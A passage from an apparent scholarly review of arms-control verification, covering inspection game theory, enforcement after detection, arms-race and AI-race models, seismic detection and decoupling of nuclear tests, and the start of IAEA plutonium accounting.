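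In Dresher's scoring, as Avenhaus and Krieger give it, the inspector gets +1 for catching a violation, −1 for missing one, and 0 if the state never cheats. The state's score is the inspector's with the sign reversed.

The smallest interesting case has two periods and one inspection. If the inspector comes in the first period while the state is behaving, the state knows that nobody can come in the second and cheats safely, which costs the inspector 1. If the inspector waits and the state behaves, the inspection is still available for the second period, so the state behaves then too and the score is 0. The other outcomes are settled in the first period. The inspector's scores are therefore:

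| | State complies in period 1 | State cheats in period 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Inspect in period 1 | −1 | +1 |
| Wait | 0 | −1 |

Neither side should be predictable. A state could beat an inspector who always waited by cheating at once, and one who always came early by cheating later. So the inspector comes in the first period with some probability *x*. Against a state that complies in that period, the inspector's average score is −*x*. Against one that cheats, it is *x* − (1 − *x*), or 2*x* − 1. The inspector can guarantee the highest average score by making these equal, which gives *x* = 1/3 and a score of −1/3. By the same calculation, the state should cheat in the first period with probability 1/3. *Recursive Inspection Games* (von Stengel, 2014) gives the same solution.

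The score of −1/3 reflects three possible outcomes. The inspector catches a violation one time in nine, the state cheats successfully four times in nine, and it never cheats the other four times. Without inspection, it would cheat successfully every time. A single visit, covering half the periods, therefore more than halves successful violations, usually without catching anyone.

For *n* periods and *k* inspections, Dresher's formula for the inspector's average score is

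−C(*n* − 1, *k*) / [C(*n*, 0) + C(*n*, 1) + … + C(*n*, *k*)]

where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* things from *n*. One inspection in ten periods gives −0.82, hardly better than no inspection. Five in ten give −0.20, which is better than one in two, although the share of periods covered is the same, because the state gets less benefit from waiting for the inspector to run out. Nine in ten give about −0.001.

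The best strategy for an inspector with very few inspections can seem odd. In *On the Inspection Game*, Ferguson and Melolidakis imagine a firm that can dump one lorryload of toxic waste into a river on each of twenty days. The firm loses 1 if it is caught and 1/2 if it disposes of the waste legally, and the inspector can visit on only one day. The inspector should visit on the first day with probability 1/2, even though a visit then leaves the firm free to dump on the other nineteen. If the probability were any lower, the firm would certainly dump that day.

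Dresher's scoring makes the gain from cheating equal to the loss from being caught. Avenhaus and Krieger also solve the two-period game for other stakes, and in the notation used here the state's average gain is G² / (2G + L). With a gain G of 1 and a penalty L of 4, the average is 1/6. With a gain of 100 and the same penalty, it is about 49, almost half of what the state would get without inspection. The average is always positive, so no penalty is large enough to make the state comply all the time.

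This result is consistent with the deterrence condition because the state can see when the inspector has used up the visit. If it couldn't, it would face a 50% chance of detection in either period, well above the 20% required in the missile example, and a penalty of 4 would easily deter cheating for a gain of 1. Avenhaus and Krieger associate unobservable inspections with instruments and remote surveillance. A treaty that allows a fixed number of visits a year, which the host can count, gives up some of the advantage of unobservable inspections.

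Von Stengel's model allows the state to cheat more than once, with a different reward each time. For example, the state might steal nuclear material several times, with the last theft worth much more than the others because it completes a bomb. The inspector would not know how many thefts had already succeeded, but surprisingly would not need to. The best inspection schedule is the same however many violations the state intends and whatever each is worth, as long as the penalty for each attempt is proportional to its reward. Von Stengel proves that the result fails without this proportionality, which would require a very large penalty for the theft that completes a bomb.

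### Announcing the odds

Maschler (1966), in *A price leadership method for solving the inspector's non-constant-sum game*, noticed that the inspector can announce a random inspection policy in advance. The state can hardly announce how often it plans to cheat, because it has already promised to comply.

In the two-period game, suppose the inspector publicly commits to inspecting in the first period with probability 1/3. The state then gains nothing by cheating in that period instead of waiting, and if the probability is very slightly higher, the state strictly prefers to wait. It therefore complies in the first period and cheats in the second only if the inspector has already used the inspection. Successful violations fall from four in nine to three in nine, and the state complies in both periods two times in three.

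The announcement leaves the inspector's average at −1/3 under Dresher's scoring, because it reduces both caught and missed violations. But that scoring treats a caught violation as a gain for the inspector, whose purpose was to prevent cheating. If the inspector instead loses 1 for a missed violation and 1/2 for a caught one, von Stengel's formulas show that the announcement halves the average loss, from 2/3 to 1/3.

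The inspector may find it hard to keep to the announcement. Once everyone expects the state to comply, the inspector has a reason to save money by not inspecting, and if the state suspects this, it will cheat. Von Stengel describes the inspector as deciding whether to inspect with a sort of roulette wheel whose odds the state can check.

False alarms add to the inspector's temptation not to inspect. In Avenhaus's model, a false alarm leaves both sides worse off. Inspecting a state that is certain to comply can only produce false alarms, so the inspector would prefer to stop. Avenhaus's solution is for the inspector always to inspect and to announce the test's sensitivity beforehand, setting it just high enough to make compliance as attractive as cheating. The state then complies. Avenhaus, von Stengel and Zamir (1995), in *Inspection Games*, their survey of the field, regard this kind of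 public commitment as a natural fit for inspection.

False alarms also affect the deterrence condition, because they punish states that comply. If an innocent state suffers a false alarm with probability *a*, at a cost of F, the condition becomes

*p* > (G + *a* × F) / (G + L)

For the missile, with a gain of 1, a penalty of 4 and F equal to 2, a false-alarm rate of 5% raises the required detection probability only from 20% to 22%. A rate of 50% raises it to 40%, because a state that expects to be accused whether or not it cheats has less reason to comply.

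In an example from Avenhaus and Krieger, the inspector has one inspection for two periods, and the state can't observe it. The state loses 10 if it is caught in a violation and 3 if there is a false alarm. An announced test can deter a violation worth 4 or 6 to the state, but no choice of sensitivity can deter one worth 12. Deterring a gain of 12 with a penalty of 10 requires at least a 55% chance of detection in each period, and a single inspection can't raise the chance above 50% in both. Only more inspections or a larger penalty would help.

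### After detection

Whether the penalty is set at 4 or 400, some government has to impose it. Fred Iklé, who later headed the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, thought the arms-control debate had neglected this. In another RAND memorandum, *The Violation of Arms-Control Agreements*, Iklé (1960) argued that the risk of detection deters a state only if the state fears consequences that outweigh its gains. He made the case to a wider audience in a January 1961 *Foreign Affairs* article, "After Detection—What?"

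Roberts (2001) returned to the article in *Revisiting Fred Iklé's 1961 Question, "After Detection—What?"* Iklé meant his title as a real question and went through the possible responses one by one, though opponents of arms control sometimes quote it as if the answer were obviously "nothing". He worried that a violator would expect to "discourage, circumvent, or absorb our reaction", in which case even excellent inspection would not deter it.

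If a state thinks there is only a chance *c* that the others will go through with the penalty, *c* × L replaces L in the deterrence condition. For the missile, a penalty of 4 that was certain to follow detection required a 20% chance of detection. If the state thinks the penalty has only a one-in-four chance of being imposed, the required chance of detection rises to 50%. Governments could therefore spend heavily on better sensors and still lose more deterrence through doubts about their resolve than the sensors add.

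Iklé expected little from world opinion because he thought people would soon forget a violation. Economic and political sanctions might work better, at least against cautious violators, but he doubted that governments would keep them up. The injured country might care more about other policies than about punishing a past violation.

Iklé divided military responses into restorative and punitive ones. A restorative response brings back the military situation that would have existed without the treaty. The violator gains if nobody notices and is no worse off if somebody does, or as Iklé put it, "heads you lose, tails we're even". L in the formula is then zero, so deterrence would require a detection probability above 100%. This is a little too pessimistic for a state that prefers the treaty to an unrestricted arms race, because it does lose something when the race resumes, but it fairly describes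 a state that signed only to slow its rivals down.

A punitive response goes further and leaves the violator worse off than if it had never cheated, for instance through a military build-up. Iklé thought this would deter better, but it requires what he called a "double sacrifice" from the countries that carry it out. They have to spend more on defence and risk a more intense arms race. A violator knows this and may reasonably doubt that they will go through with it. A build-up also takes years, and against a decisive technology it has to take effect before the technology works.

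Governments also need evidence that will persuade others. Iklé wanted it to look authoritative and impartial to the public, and an alarm with a 16% chance of being real doesn't qualify. The *p* in the deterrence condition should therefore be the chance of finding evidence good enough to act on, which may be much lower than the chance that an instrument registers something. Roberts's example is "yellow rain". In the 1980s the Reagan administration accused the Soviet Union and its allies of using chemical and biological weapons in Afghanistan and Southeast Asia. It failed to make the case, and many friendly governments decided that they couldn't rely on American evidence. Roberts adds that some governments presumably find it more convenient to argue about the evidence than to join the punishment.

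Forty years after Iklé's article, Roberts thought the prospects had improved in some ways. The United States had joined more than 30 arms-control measures, many with their own bodies for dealing with suspected violations. Governments had also learned more about when sanctions work. Robert Gallucci, who negotiated with North Korea for the United States in the 1990s, said sanctions had played an important part in the concessions he obtained, although North Korea tested a nuclear weapon in 2006.

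The spread of treaties with many members had also created a problem that Iklé, writing mainly about the Soviet Union, had less reason to consider. A particular violation may endanger only a few members. Roberts observed that Middle Eastern members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which is meant to stop the spread of nuclear weapons, took little interest in North Korea's cheating, and that East Asian members took little interest in Iraq's. A violator that threatens only its neighbours can hope that only they will take on the burden of punishing it. A technology that endangered every member would give them all a reason to share that burden, provided they agreed about the danger.

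## Models of arms races and the cost of being inspected

Rival governments deal with each other for decades, whereas the simplest deterrence condition treats cheating as a single gamble. Each government may keep a treaty this year partly because it wants the treaty to last. The threat of returning to the arms race can by itself deter cheating if both sides dislike the race and discover cheating soon enough.

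### How long cheating can go unnoticed

Suppose two states each get a payoff of c in every period in which both hold back. A state that cheats gets a higher payoff, t, until the other side finds out after D periods. From then on both of them race, and each gets only p. States also care less about the future than about the present, so each values a payoff one period ahead at a fraction d of the same payoff today. Over an endless series of periods, holding back is at least as good as cheating when

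c ≥ t(1 − d^D) + p × d^D

The right-hand side is a weighted average of t and p, and a longer lag gives more weight to t. With c = 3, t = 5, p = 1 and d = 0.9, it comes to:

| Periods before detection | Average value of cheating | Value of holding back |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.40 | 3 |
| 3 | 2.08 | 3 |
| 6 | 2.87 | 3 |
| 7 | 3.09 | 3 |

Restraint survives a lag of at most six periods. More patient states can tolerate slower inspectors. The longest workable lag is thirteen periods if d is 0.95 and three if d is 0.8. Leaders who expect to lose office soon, or who think the treaty will collapse anyway, have a low d.

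False alarms have much the same effect as impatience. Suppose each period carries a 5% chance that an innocent mistake ends the treaty permanently. Each side then discounts the treaty's future benefits by another 5% a period, so 0.855 replaces 0.9 in the comparison, and the longest workable lag falls from six periods to four.

A state that is ahead may not mind the race as much as its rival does. If racing is worth 2 to the leader instead of 1, the leader will keep the treaty only if it expects detection within three periods. If racing is worth more than 3, the leader won't want the treaty at all, however good the inspectors are.

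All of this assumes that punishment eventually comes. If the cheat wins permanently before anyone notices, it collects at least 5 in every period, which is more than the 3 it would get from restraint, however patient it is. Suppose detection takes three periods and the secret project might succeed just before then. If victory is worth 5 a period, restraint survives as long as the chance of success is below about 31%. If victory is worth 50 a period, that chance has to be below about 2.6%. When a technology is decisive, inspectors therefore have to find the secret project before it succeeds.

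### Why states refuse inspectors

States seldom invite inspectors in, even though arms races are expensive and early detection can make restraint possible. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) attributes this to a trade-off between transparency and security: the access that proves a state is keeping its promises can also show a rival how to attack it.

Their model has two states, one that could build a new weapon and one that wants to prevent it. In each round the second state either offers a settlement of whatever the two are quarrelling about or takes costly action, such as an attack, sanctions or an arms build-up of its own. The first state decides whether to open itself to monitoring and whether to accept the offer. If it accepts, it can still work on the weapon in secret, at some cost and with some chance of success. Monitoring may miss this work, but it never gives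 a false alarm. (Coe and Vaynman say that a modest rate of false alarms would make deals harder without changing the main results.)

A deal saves both sides the cost of arming and of responding to it. The second state can use part of that saving to reward the first for holding back, and can withdraw the reward if it discovers cheating. In simplified notation, the reward is large enough when

d × [s + m(1 − s)] × S ≥ d × s × G − k

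Here s is the chance that one round of secret work produces the weapon, and m is the chance that monitors detect work that hasn't yet succeeded. S is the total saving from the deal, G is how much better off the cheat would be with the weapon than under punishment, and k is the cost of one round of work. The left side is the reward the cheat can expect to lose, and the right side is the cheat's expected profit.

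Suppose d is 0.9, S is 3, G is 5 and k is 0.1. Monitors then need a 12% chance of detecting the project if it has a 20% chance of success each round, and a 59% chance if it has a 50% chance of success. Coe and Vaynman call this minimum the transparency requirement. It is higher for a complete ban on nuclear weapons than for a limit of a hundred weapons, as Caughley also expected.

Sometimes satellites and spies are enough to meet the requirement, and the states can make a deal without inspections. Otherwise the first state has to let inspectors in. But inspectors who visit a base to look for banned missiles also learn where the guards stand and what else is stored there. Beyond some level of openness, the second state gains more by exploiting this knowledge than by keeping the deal. If that level gives a 40% chance of detection, a deal is possible for the slow project in the example but not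 for the fast one.

The model implies that if inspection revealed nothing except compliance, the two states could always make a deal, even over a decisive weapon that one could build quickly and the other could answer only slowly. Monitoring could then be as close to perfect as necessary. The slower state would see cheating at once and respond no more slowly than it would without a treaty, so signing would not weaken it militarily. Both states would gain, including whichever was ahead, because both would save the cost of the race.

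This seems to conflict with the repeated game, where restraint always fails if a cheater can win before being detected. The results differ because Coe and Vaynman assume that inspectors can become as good as the deal requires. That assumption is reasonable for a large shipyard, but it is weakest for a small project that looks like civilian research, where even the most access that is practicable may not be enough.

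Coe and Vaynman tested the theory on three groups of negotiations that differed in period, weapons and the states involved. For each, they used documents and histories to work out how policymakers judged the temptation to cheat, their own ability to detect cheating, and the danger of admitting inspectors.

Coe and Vaynman's most striking case is Iraq, which had suspended its weapons programmes by 1996 but kept obstructing inspectors. The inspectors wanted access to Saddam Hussein's palaces and to the office that had hidden the weapons programmes and also ran his personal security. Meanwhile, the United States was helping his opponents try to overthrow him, and the CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams. In recorded meetings, Saddam and his officials discussed whether the inspectors' requests would endanger the regime. American officials took the obstruction as a sign that he was hiding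 weapons. Coe and Vaynman conclude that the two countries would have avoided the 2003 war if Iraq had not faced a trade-off between proving it had disarmed and protecting the regime. That is hard to establish, since a government trying to remove Saddam might not have settled for disarming him.

Between the world wars, the great powers limited large warships, which spies could easily see under construction, but not armies or air forces. The British Admiralty feared that inspections would reveal how far its stocks had dwindled. If France saw the "bareness of the cupboard", as the First Lord of the Admiralty put it, it might stop believing Britain's promise to defend it.

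The Cold War evidence is more like an experiment, because Coe and Vaynman compare pairs of similar negotiations. A proposed freeze on missiles failed in 1964, while the later SALT I talks succeeded after reconnaissance satellites had improved. Talks on intermediate-range missiles failed in the early 1980s and succeeded in 1987, once negotiators had designed inspections that revealed less. Leaders and other conditions also changed between the two talks in each pair. The arms races in all three settings account for almost 40% of the world's military spending over two centuries. The theory therefore covers important cases, but this share doesn't measure how much of the spending the trade-off caused.

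### Which technologies states can open to inspection

The trade-off is worse for some technologies than for others. In a 2023 study of dual-use technology, Vaynman and Tristan Volpe examined why by asking how easily an outsider can distinguish a technology's military uses from its civilian ones, and how widely armed forces and the civilian economy use it. Inspectors need more access when the uses look alike, and the same access exposes more secrets when the technology is widely used. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) applies this analysis to AI.

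They compiled a list of 24 technologies with which modern states have armed themselves. Some changed character over time, which gave 29 cases:

| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| **Military use easy to recognise** | 2 cases, such as long-range missiles since 1970. Agreements with few obstacles. | 16 cases, such as warships and aircraft. Many agreements, relying on intelligence or tightly restricted inspections. |
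| **Military use hard to recognise** | 6 cases, such as nuclear technology. Some agreements, often narrow or with intrusive inspections. | 5 cases, such as cyber weapons and drones. Almost no agreements. |

The only agreement in the bottom-right group is the Biological Weapons Convention, which has serious verification problems. Nuclear technology is also hard to judge from outside, but nuclear plants are separate from most military activity, so a state can show them to inspectors without revealing much about its tanks or aircraft.

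Vaynman and Volpe explain the success of SALT I differently from Coe and Vaynman, pointing to changes in the rockets as well as in the satellites used to observe them. In the early 1960s the Soviet Union used the same boosters and launch sites for space flights and missiles, which made the missiles hard to count from above. By 1971 the space rockets had grown larger and the missiles had moved into silos, so American analysts could easily tell them apart. Both explanations are plausible, but with only one success and one failure to compare, it is hard to say how much each change contributed.

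Covering every technology on a list is a better test than picking a few convenient examples, but the researchers who proposed the theory also decided which group each technology belonged to, and one group contains only two cases. They expect arms control for military AI to fail because it will be both hard to recognise and in use everywhere. This prediction extends the theory beyond the cases that support it, because they left out technologies that mainly improve other weapons, and AI is largely one of these. They suggest regulating what states do with such technologies instead of who has them. As they acknowledge, a state could then respond only after the damage was done, which is little help against threshold harm.

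Katzke and Futerman agree that a treaty on AI in general would probably fail. They expect better results from a ban on building superintelligence, meaning AI that vastly exceeds human ability at nearly every mental task. Building it would require enormous data centres, unlike most civilian AI work, and no economy depends on it yet because it doesn't exist. States could also keep the computers that train the largest models separate from those that run military systems, so that inspecting the first would reveal little about the second. Katzke and Futerman concede that all this would be harder if developers could spread the training across many sites or use much less hardware.

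### When knowing more about a rival makes things worse

Inspections may also reveal how close a rival is to catching up. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman studied the effect of such knowledge in *Racing to the precipice* (2013), which models several teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Each team's capability is drawn at random, and each team chooses a safety level from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. If the winner has chosen a safety level of 0.7, there is a 30% chance of disaster. The model also includes a level of "enmity" between teams. At full enmity, a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster, and at zero it doesn't care who wins.

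Their formulas give the following risks of disaster when capability ranges from 0 to 2, so that the best team can be ahead by more than anyone could gain from recklessness:

| | Teams know nobody's capability | Each knows only its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, full enmity | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Two teams, half enmity | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| Five teams, full enmity | 60% | 67% | 67% |

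A team that doesn't know where it stands in the race has less reason to take risks. When every team's capability is public, a leader with a rival close behind has to cut precautions to stay ahead. With two teams at full enmity, the leader's safety level equals its lead, up to a maximum of 1, so a lead of 0.3 means a 70% chance of disaster.

If both teams agreed to take full precautions, the leader would still win, and its chance of success would rise from 30% to 100%. The laggard would gain nothing, because at full enmity it regards losing as no better than disaster. It would also be tempted to cheat, since it could win by lowering its safety level to just under 0.7 while the leader kept its promise. The leader would therefore need some way to check the laggard's precautions. At half enmity, both teams would gain from the agreement, although the laggard would still do better by cheating.

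The model's least realistic assumption is that the team with the highest score always wins. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) allows for luck, so a small advantage improves a state's chances without guaranteeing victory. It is then usually safer for where each state stands to be public than private. A state that discovers it is far behind may reduce its effort, and one that is only slightly behind has less to gain from cutting corners. Openness increases the danger only when a small advantage almost decides the race.

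They illustrate this with four historical cases, one for each combination of a large or small gap and public or private information. One is the missile race of the late 1950s, when Nikita Khrushchev boasted that Soviet factories were turning out missiles like sausages. The US Air Force believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead, and the United States rushed to build its own missiles. In 1961 the United States learned that the Soviet Union had four intercontinental missiles, while it had 40. Reliable inspection might have prevented some of the panic. But the United States kept building after it learned the truth and had more than 1,000 by 1965, so ignorance can't have been the only cause of the buildup. The four cases illustrate the model more than they test it, because there is only one for each combination.

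Neither model includes a treaty, and verification doesn't have to make rivals' capabilities public. A neutral inspector could report that neither state had a banned project without saying how quickly either could build one. Coe and Vaynman suggest a similar arrangement to protect military secrets, although both states would have to trust the inspector to report cheating and keep out spies.

### Paying a laggard with knowledge

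The leader in an arms race might be able to persuade its rival to stop with little inspection. *The IAEA Solution*, a preliminary working paper by Stafford and Trager (2022), considers a deal like the one in the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which promised civilian nuclear technology to states that gave up the bomb.

In the model, two states do AI research over many periods. Each discovery has immediate uses, but research sometimes causes accidents that hurt both states. At some unknown point, a discovery produces an AI so powerful that the first state to reach it gains a lasting advantage. Under the deal, the laggard stops its own research. Each time the leader discovers something new, it gives the laggard one older discovery, so the gap between them stays the same. If either state breaks the deal, the race resumes.

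The leader clearly gains, because it is certain to win and there are fewer accidents when only one state is experimenting. The laggard receives technology in return for giving up its chance of winning. When the stakes are high, the deal may work only if the gap between them is neither too small nor too large. In one of Stafford and Trager's examples, the laggard prefers to race when it is one discovery behind and the leader prefers to race when it is three or more ahead, so they cooperate only when the gap is two.

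Paying the laggard in money is sometimes less reliable than sharing discoveries with it. A leader that paid money would keep pulling ahead until the laggard was no longer a threat, and then stop paying. A laggard that foresaw this would never agree. Sharing discoveries keeps the laggard close enough to resume the race, so the leader has a continuing reason to keep its word.

Two further versions of the model drop the assumption that each side can see what the other is doing. In one, the laggard can do research in secret, and the leader finds out only if the research causes an accident or the laggard openly uses the results. In the other, the laggard can't see the leader's discoveries, so the leader hands over one at fixed intervals. In both, the deal can still hold under some conditions, such as when the final breakthrough is a long way off. Restraint without inspectors is therefore possible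 in principle, but Stafford and Trager think the real world may require some way of detecting cheating on a large scale.

The larger difficulty is that the laggard must agree to let its rival gain a lasting advantage, and the model includes no way to limit what the winner does afterwards. The leader also keeps developing the dangerous technology. The deal can prevent a reckless race, but if one side's success is enough to cause the harm, the deal only determines which side causes it.

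Rivals have more reason to share methods for keeping AI under control. As *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) points out, no state benefits when a rival loses control of a superintelligence. The leader could therefore gain from sharing such methods even if the laggard offered nothing in return, at least if the methods didn't also help the laggard build more powerful systems.

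### Whether the leader should want to win

Katzke and Futerman argue that the leader should not want to race. They start from two assumptions made by people who favour a race: that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, and that governments are rational and understand this. If so, they argue, rivals might attack the leading project before it succeeded. A system strong enough to defeat every army would also be catastrophic if its makers lost control of it, and progress fast enough to produce such an advantage would leave little time to learn how to control it. Even if the project succeeded, it would give a few people enough power to overthrow their own democracy.

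They conclude that the race is a trust dilemma, in which each state prefers to hold back if it expects the other to do the same. In a prisoner's dilemma, by contrast, each state does better by racing whatever the other does. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) models AI competition as a prisoner's dilemma. It defines a state's security as its own capability minus some multiple of its rival's, so a state that pauses alone always becomes less secure. But that measure has no term for disaster. The two analyses disagree mostly about whether governments fear the technology itself as much as they fear each other.

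In Katzke and Futerman's example of a trust dilemma, each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. A state should then hold back if it thinks there is more than a one-in-nine chance that its rival will too. With payoffs like these, even poor verification would be enough to justify holding back.

The model's weakness is that it assigns a payoff of 0 to a state left behind by a rival with superintelligence. That is only one point worse than a race, although the argument assumes that the loser would be at the winner's mercy. If that payoff is −100 and the others stay the same, a state needs to be about 93% sure that its rival will hold back before it does the same. The situation is still a trust dilemma, but verification now has to be very good. Katzke and Futerman also say that states which recognised each other as rational would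 need little enforcement, which seems optimistic when one mistake could be fatal.

Another of their examples shows more directly how verification could help the leading country. The United States is about to build a superintelligence and sees a 10% chance of losing control of it. It also sees a 20% chance that China will build one if the United States holds back, which it considers just as bad. Katzke and Futerman accept that a government concerned only with its own survival would go ahead. But if inspections reduced the Chinese risk to 5%, the same government would be safer holding back. If it put its own risk of losing control at only 1%, inspections would have to bring the Chinese risk below 1% to make holding back safer.

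## What instruments and field trials have shown

The models take the chance of detection as given. Scientists have tried to measure it for a few kinds of violation, most thoroughly for underground nuclear explosions. Countries set off well over a thousand of these during the Cold War, so seismologists had plenty of examples.

### Telling a bomb from an earthquake

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 bans nuclear explosions of any size. It is not in force because nine of the 44 states that must ratify it have not, but its monitoring network is already running. CTBTO (2026), a statement from the Vienna organisation that runs the network, lists 307 certified facilities out of a planned 337. Some detect sound in the oceans or the air, some sample the air for radioactive material, and others use seismometers, which matter most for detecting underground tests.

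An explosion pushes outward on the rock in all directions, producing strong P-waves, which push and pull along their direction of travel. In an earthquake, blocks of rock slide past each other, producing strong S-waves, which arrive later and shake from side to side, and strong waves along the Earth's surface. To distinguish the two, analysts compare the different waves from each event. At long distances, an earthquake has larger surface waves than an explosion with equally strong P-waves. Small events make surface waves too weak to measure, so analysts instead compare P-waves with S-waves at high frequencies, using stations within about 1,600 km. They also estimate depth, because an event more than 10 km down is unlikely to be a bomb.

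Analysts looking for nuclear tests have to rule out a great many earthquakes. *The Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* (2012), by the US National Research Council, estimates that about 21 seismic events a day exceed magnitude 4, with roughly ten times as many for each unit decrease in magnitude, or about 77,000 a year above magnitude 3. If analysts mistook one in a thousand of these for an explosion, they would raise 77 false alarms a year, and in most years there would be no real test to find.

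The Council's committee converted the magnitude *m* of a small explosion into its yield *Y*, in thousands of tonnes of TNT, with the formula

*m* = 4.45 + log₁₀(*Y*)

This holds for hard rock that carries seismic waves well, as in North Korea and most of Russia. The committee estimated that the network had a 90% chance of detecting an event of magnitude 3.4, or about 90 tonnes, in Asia, Europe and North Africa. The worldwide figure was magnitude 3.8, or about 220 tonnes. In places such as Iran, where the rock weakens the waves, an explosion must be about two and a half times as large to produce the same magnitude. For comparison, the Hiroshima bomb had a yield of about 15,000 tonnes.

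The CTBTO's current figure, which looks worse, measures a different capability from the committee's. In February 2026 the CTBTO's head, Robert Floyd, put the network's capability at about 500 tonnes for identifying an event as consistent with a nuclear test. The committee counted any event that at least three stations would probably record, which is enough to locate it. It thought that confirming such a small explosion as nuclear would probably take more evidence, such as radioactive debris or an inspection.

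North Korea has conducted the only undisputed nuclear tests since 1998. The first, in 2006, had a yield of less than 1,000 tonnes of TNT, and the monitoring network was far from complete. Seismologists still detected and located the test and identified it as an explosion. About two weeks later, a station in northern Canada picked up radioactive xenon, a gas that seeps out through cracks in the rock. The second test, in 2009, was larger, but the network found no xenon from it. The seismic records showed an explosion but could not by themselves show that it was nuclear. A station in Japan detected xenon from the third test, in 2013, 55 days after the explosion.

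The network has detected all six North Korean tests, but North Korea announced them, set them off at a known site, and wanted the world to notice.

### Muffling the explosion

A state that wanted to hide a test could set off the bomb in a large underground cavity, a method specialists call decoupling. A bomb packed tightly against rock crushes and cracks the rock and sends out strong seismic waves. In a big enough cavity, much of the energy raises the gas pressure instead, and the walls flex without breaking.

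Decoupling, which muffles an explosion's seismic waves by setting it off in a cavity, works at least on a small scale. In the American Sterling test of 1966, a 380-tonne nuclear explosion in a salt cavity produced waves like those of a 5.4-tonne explosion in solid rock, about a 70-fold reduction. A larger Soviet test at Azgir in 1976 achieved only a 10- to 20-fold reduction. These are the only two nuclear tests that the National Research Council accepted as known cases of decoupling, and earlier nuclear explosions had created both cavities. Nobody has tried decoupling a nuclear explosion in hard rock. The Council's committee assumed a 20- to 40-fold reduction for hard rock, based on small chemical explosions.

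The committee also looked at detection from the cheat's side. A 90% chance of detection is a comfortable standard for the monitors, but a state that wants a 90% chance of escaping has to use a bomb about three times smaller. The committee's figures give these upper limits for such a state:

| Seismic stations | Bomb packed in rock | Bomb in a salt cavity | Bomb in a hard-rock cavity |
|---|---|---|---|
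| More than 1,600 km away | 40 tonnes | 2,500 tonnes | 700–1,400 tonnes |
| Within 1,600 km | 6 tonnes | 400 tonnes | 100–200 tonnes |

The first row covers Asia, Europe, North Africa and North America. It suggests that a state could hide a test of 2,500 tonnes, but the committee warned against reading the numbers as practical limits. The cavity's volume has to grow in proportion to the yield, and the cavity must be deep enough that the weight of the rock above is at least twice the pressure of the gas. Large, deep cavities tend to collapse. Salt is the easiest material to hollow out because water dissolves it, but suitable salt domes exist in few places and the work would probably attract attention. Russia lost many of its domes to Kazakhstan when the Soviet Union broke up. Hard rock is stronger but has cracks, and a muffled explosion doesn't melt or crush the surrounding rock in ways that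 might seal them, so radioactive gas escapes more easily.

A state could also try to hide a test among the blasts at a mine. But miners set off their charges in rapid sequence, which looks different on a seismograph from one large explosion, and the bomb would have to be less than a tenth the size of the blasts covering it. The committee thought it impractical to hide a test larger than 10 to 50 tonnes this way.

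Weapons designers have usually wanted several tests of a new weapon, and the chance of hiding them all falls with each one. If the chances are independent, a state with a 90% chance of hiding one test has an 81% chance of hiding two and a 73% chance of hiding three.

The committee concluded that a state could credibly hide a test only if the yield was below a few thousand tonnes, or at most a few hundred tonnes at well-monitored places. In Asia, Europe, North Africa and North America, where nearby stations improve detection, the yield would have to stay below 1,000 tonnes to keep the chance of detection down to 10%. Remote instruments have essentially no chance of detecting tests below a tonne. Russia might use such tests to maintain its weapons, but the committee found no significant advantage that any state would gain from them. The advanced designs that the United States once explored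 would have needed several tests of several thousand tonnes each, which the network would probably detect.

A wide range of tests could evade the test ban, but most would be of limited military use. The main exception is that an experienced nuclear power might develop a new low-yield battlefield weapon. A test ban also can't stop a state from building a simple fission bomb, which requires no test.

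### Two small tremors in June 2020

In February 2026 the United States accused China of carrying out a muffled nuclear test on 22 June 2020, which China denied. Arms Control Today's *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations* reports that an American official put the event's magnitude at 2.75. The event could have been an earthquake. If it was an explosion, the committee's formula gives a yield of about 20 tonnes for a bomb packed in rock, or 400 to 800 tonnes if a hard-rock cavity muffled it by the assumed factor of 20 to 40.

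Floyd first said that the network had detected nothing consistent with a nuclear test. Eleven days later he added that it had recorded two very small events, 12 seconds apart, and that nobody could confidently determine their cause from this data alone. The two statements are compatible, but each side could quote them in its favor. JIIA's *Allegations of a Chinese Nuclear Test* (2026), a commentary from a Japanese foreign-policy institute, notes that the estimated locations were well over 100 km from China's test site at Lop Nur. A seismologist who spoke to NPR (2026) said the signal was weak and recorded by only one station, and thought a test could be neither confirmed nor ruled out. CSIS's *Satellite Imagery Analysis of China’s Alleged 2020 Nuclear Test at Lop Nur* found that satellite photographs didn't settle the matter either.

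If the treaty were in force, another member could request an inspection, but inspectors might not know where to look. The treaty limits the search to 1,000 square kilometres, the area of a circle about 36 km across, and the two estimated locations are nearly 60 km apart.

More research might narrow the uncertainty. The 2012 committee recommended new experiments on decoupling, and American laboratories have since begun them. In October 2023 Los Alamos National Laboratory and its partners detonated 16.3 tonnes of chemical explosive in an underground chamber in Nevada, and they planned two more explosions for 2026 and 2027. On 30 September 2026 the United States carried out an underground chemical explosion focused on detecting decoupled tests (Singh, 2026, *US says it conducted experiment aimed at improving ability to detect nuclear*). But chemical explosives release their energy less densely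 than a nuclear bomb, so the results will still need some extrapolation.

### Keeping accounts of plutonium

A test comes late in a weapons programme. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) tries to detect a programme earlier, when a state takes nuclear material from a civilian plant. It measures this material in "significant quantities". One significant quantity is roughly the amount from which a state might make one bomb, allowing for losses in manufacture. It is 8 kg for plutonium and, for highly enriched uranium, 25 kg of uranium-235, the isotope that matters for a bomb.

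The basic method is bookkeeping. Inspectors take the amount of plutonium in the plant at the start of a period, add what came in, subtract what went out, and compare the result with the amount there at the end. The difference is called "material unaccounted for". It is almost never zero, because every measurement has error and some plutonium sticks to pipes and tanks.

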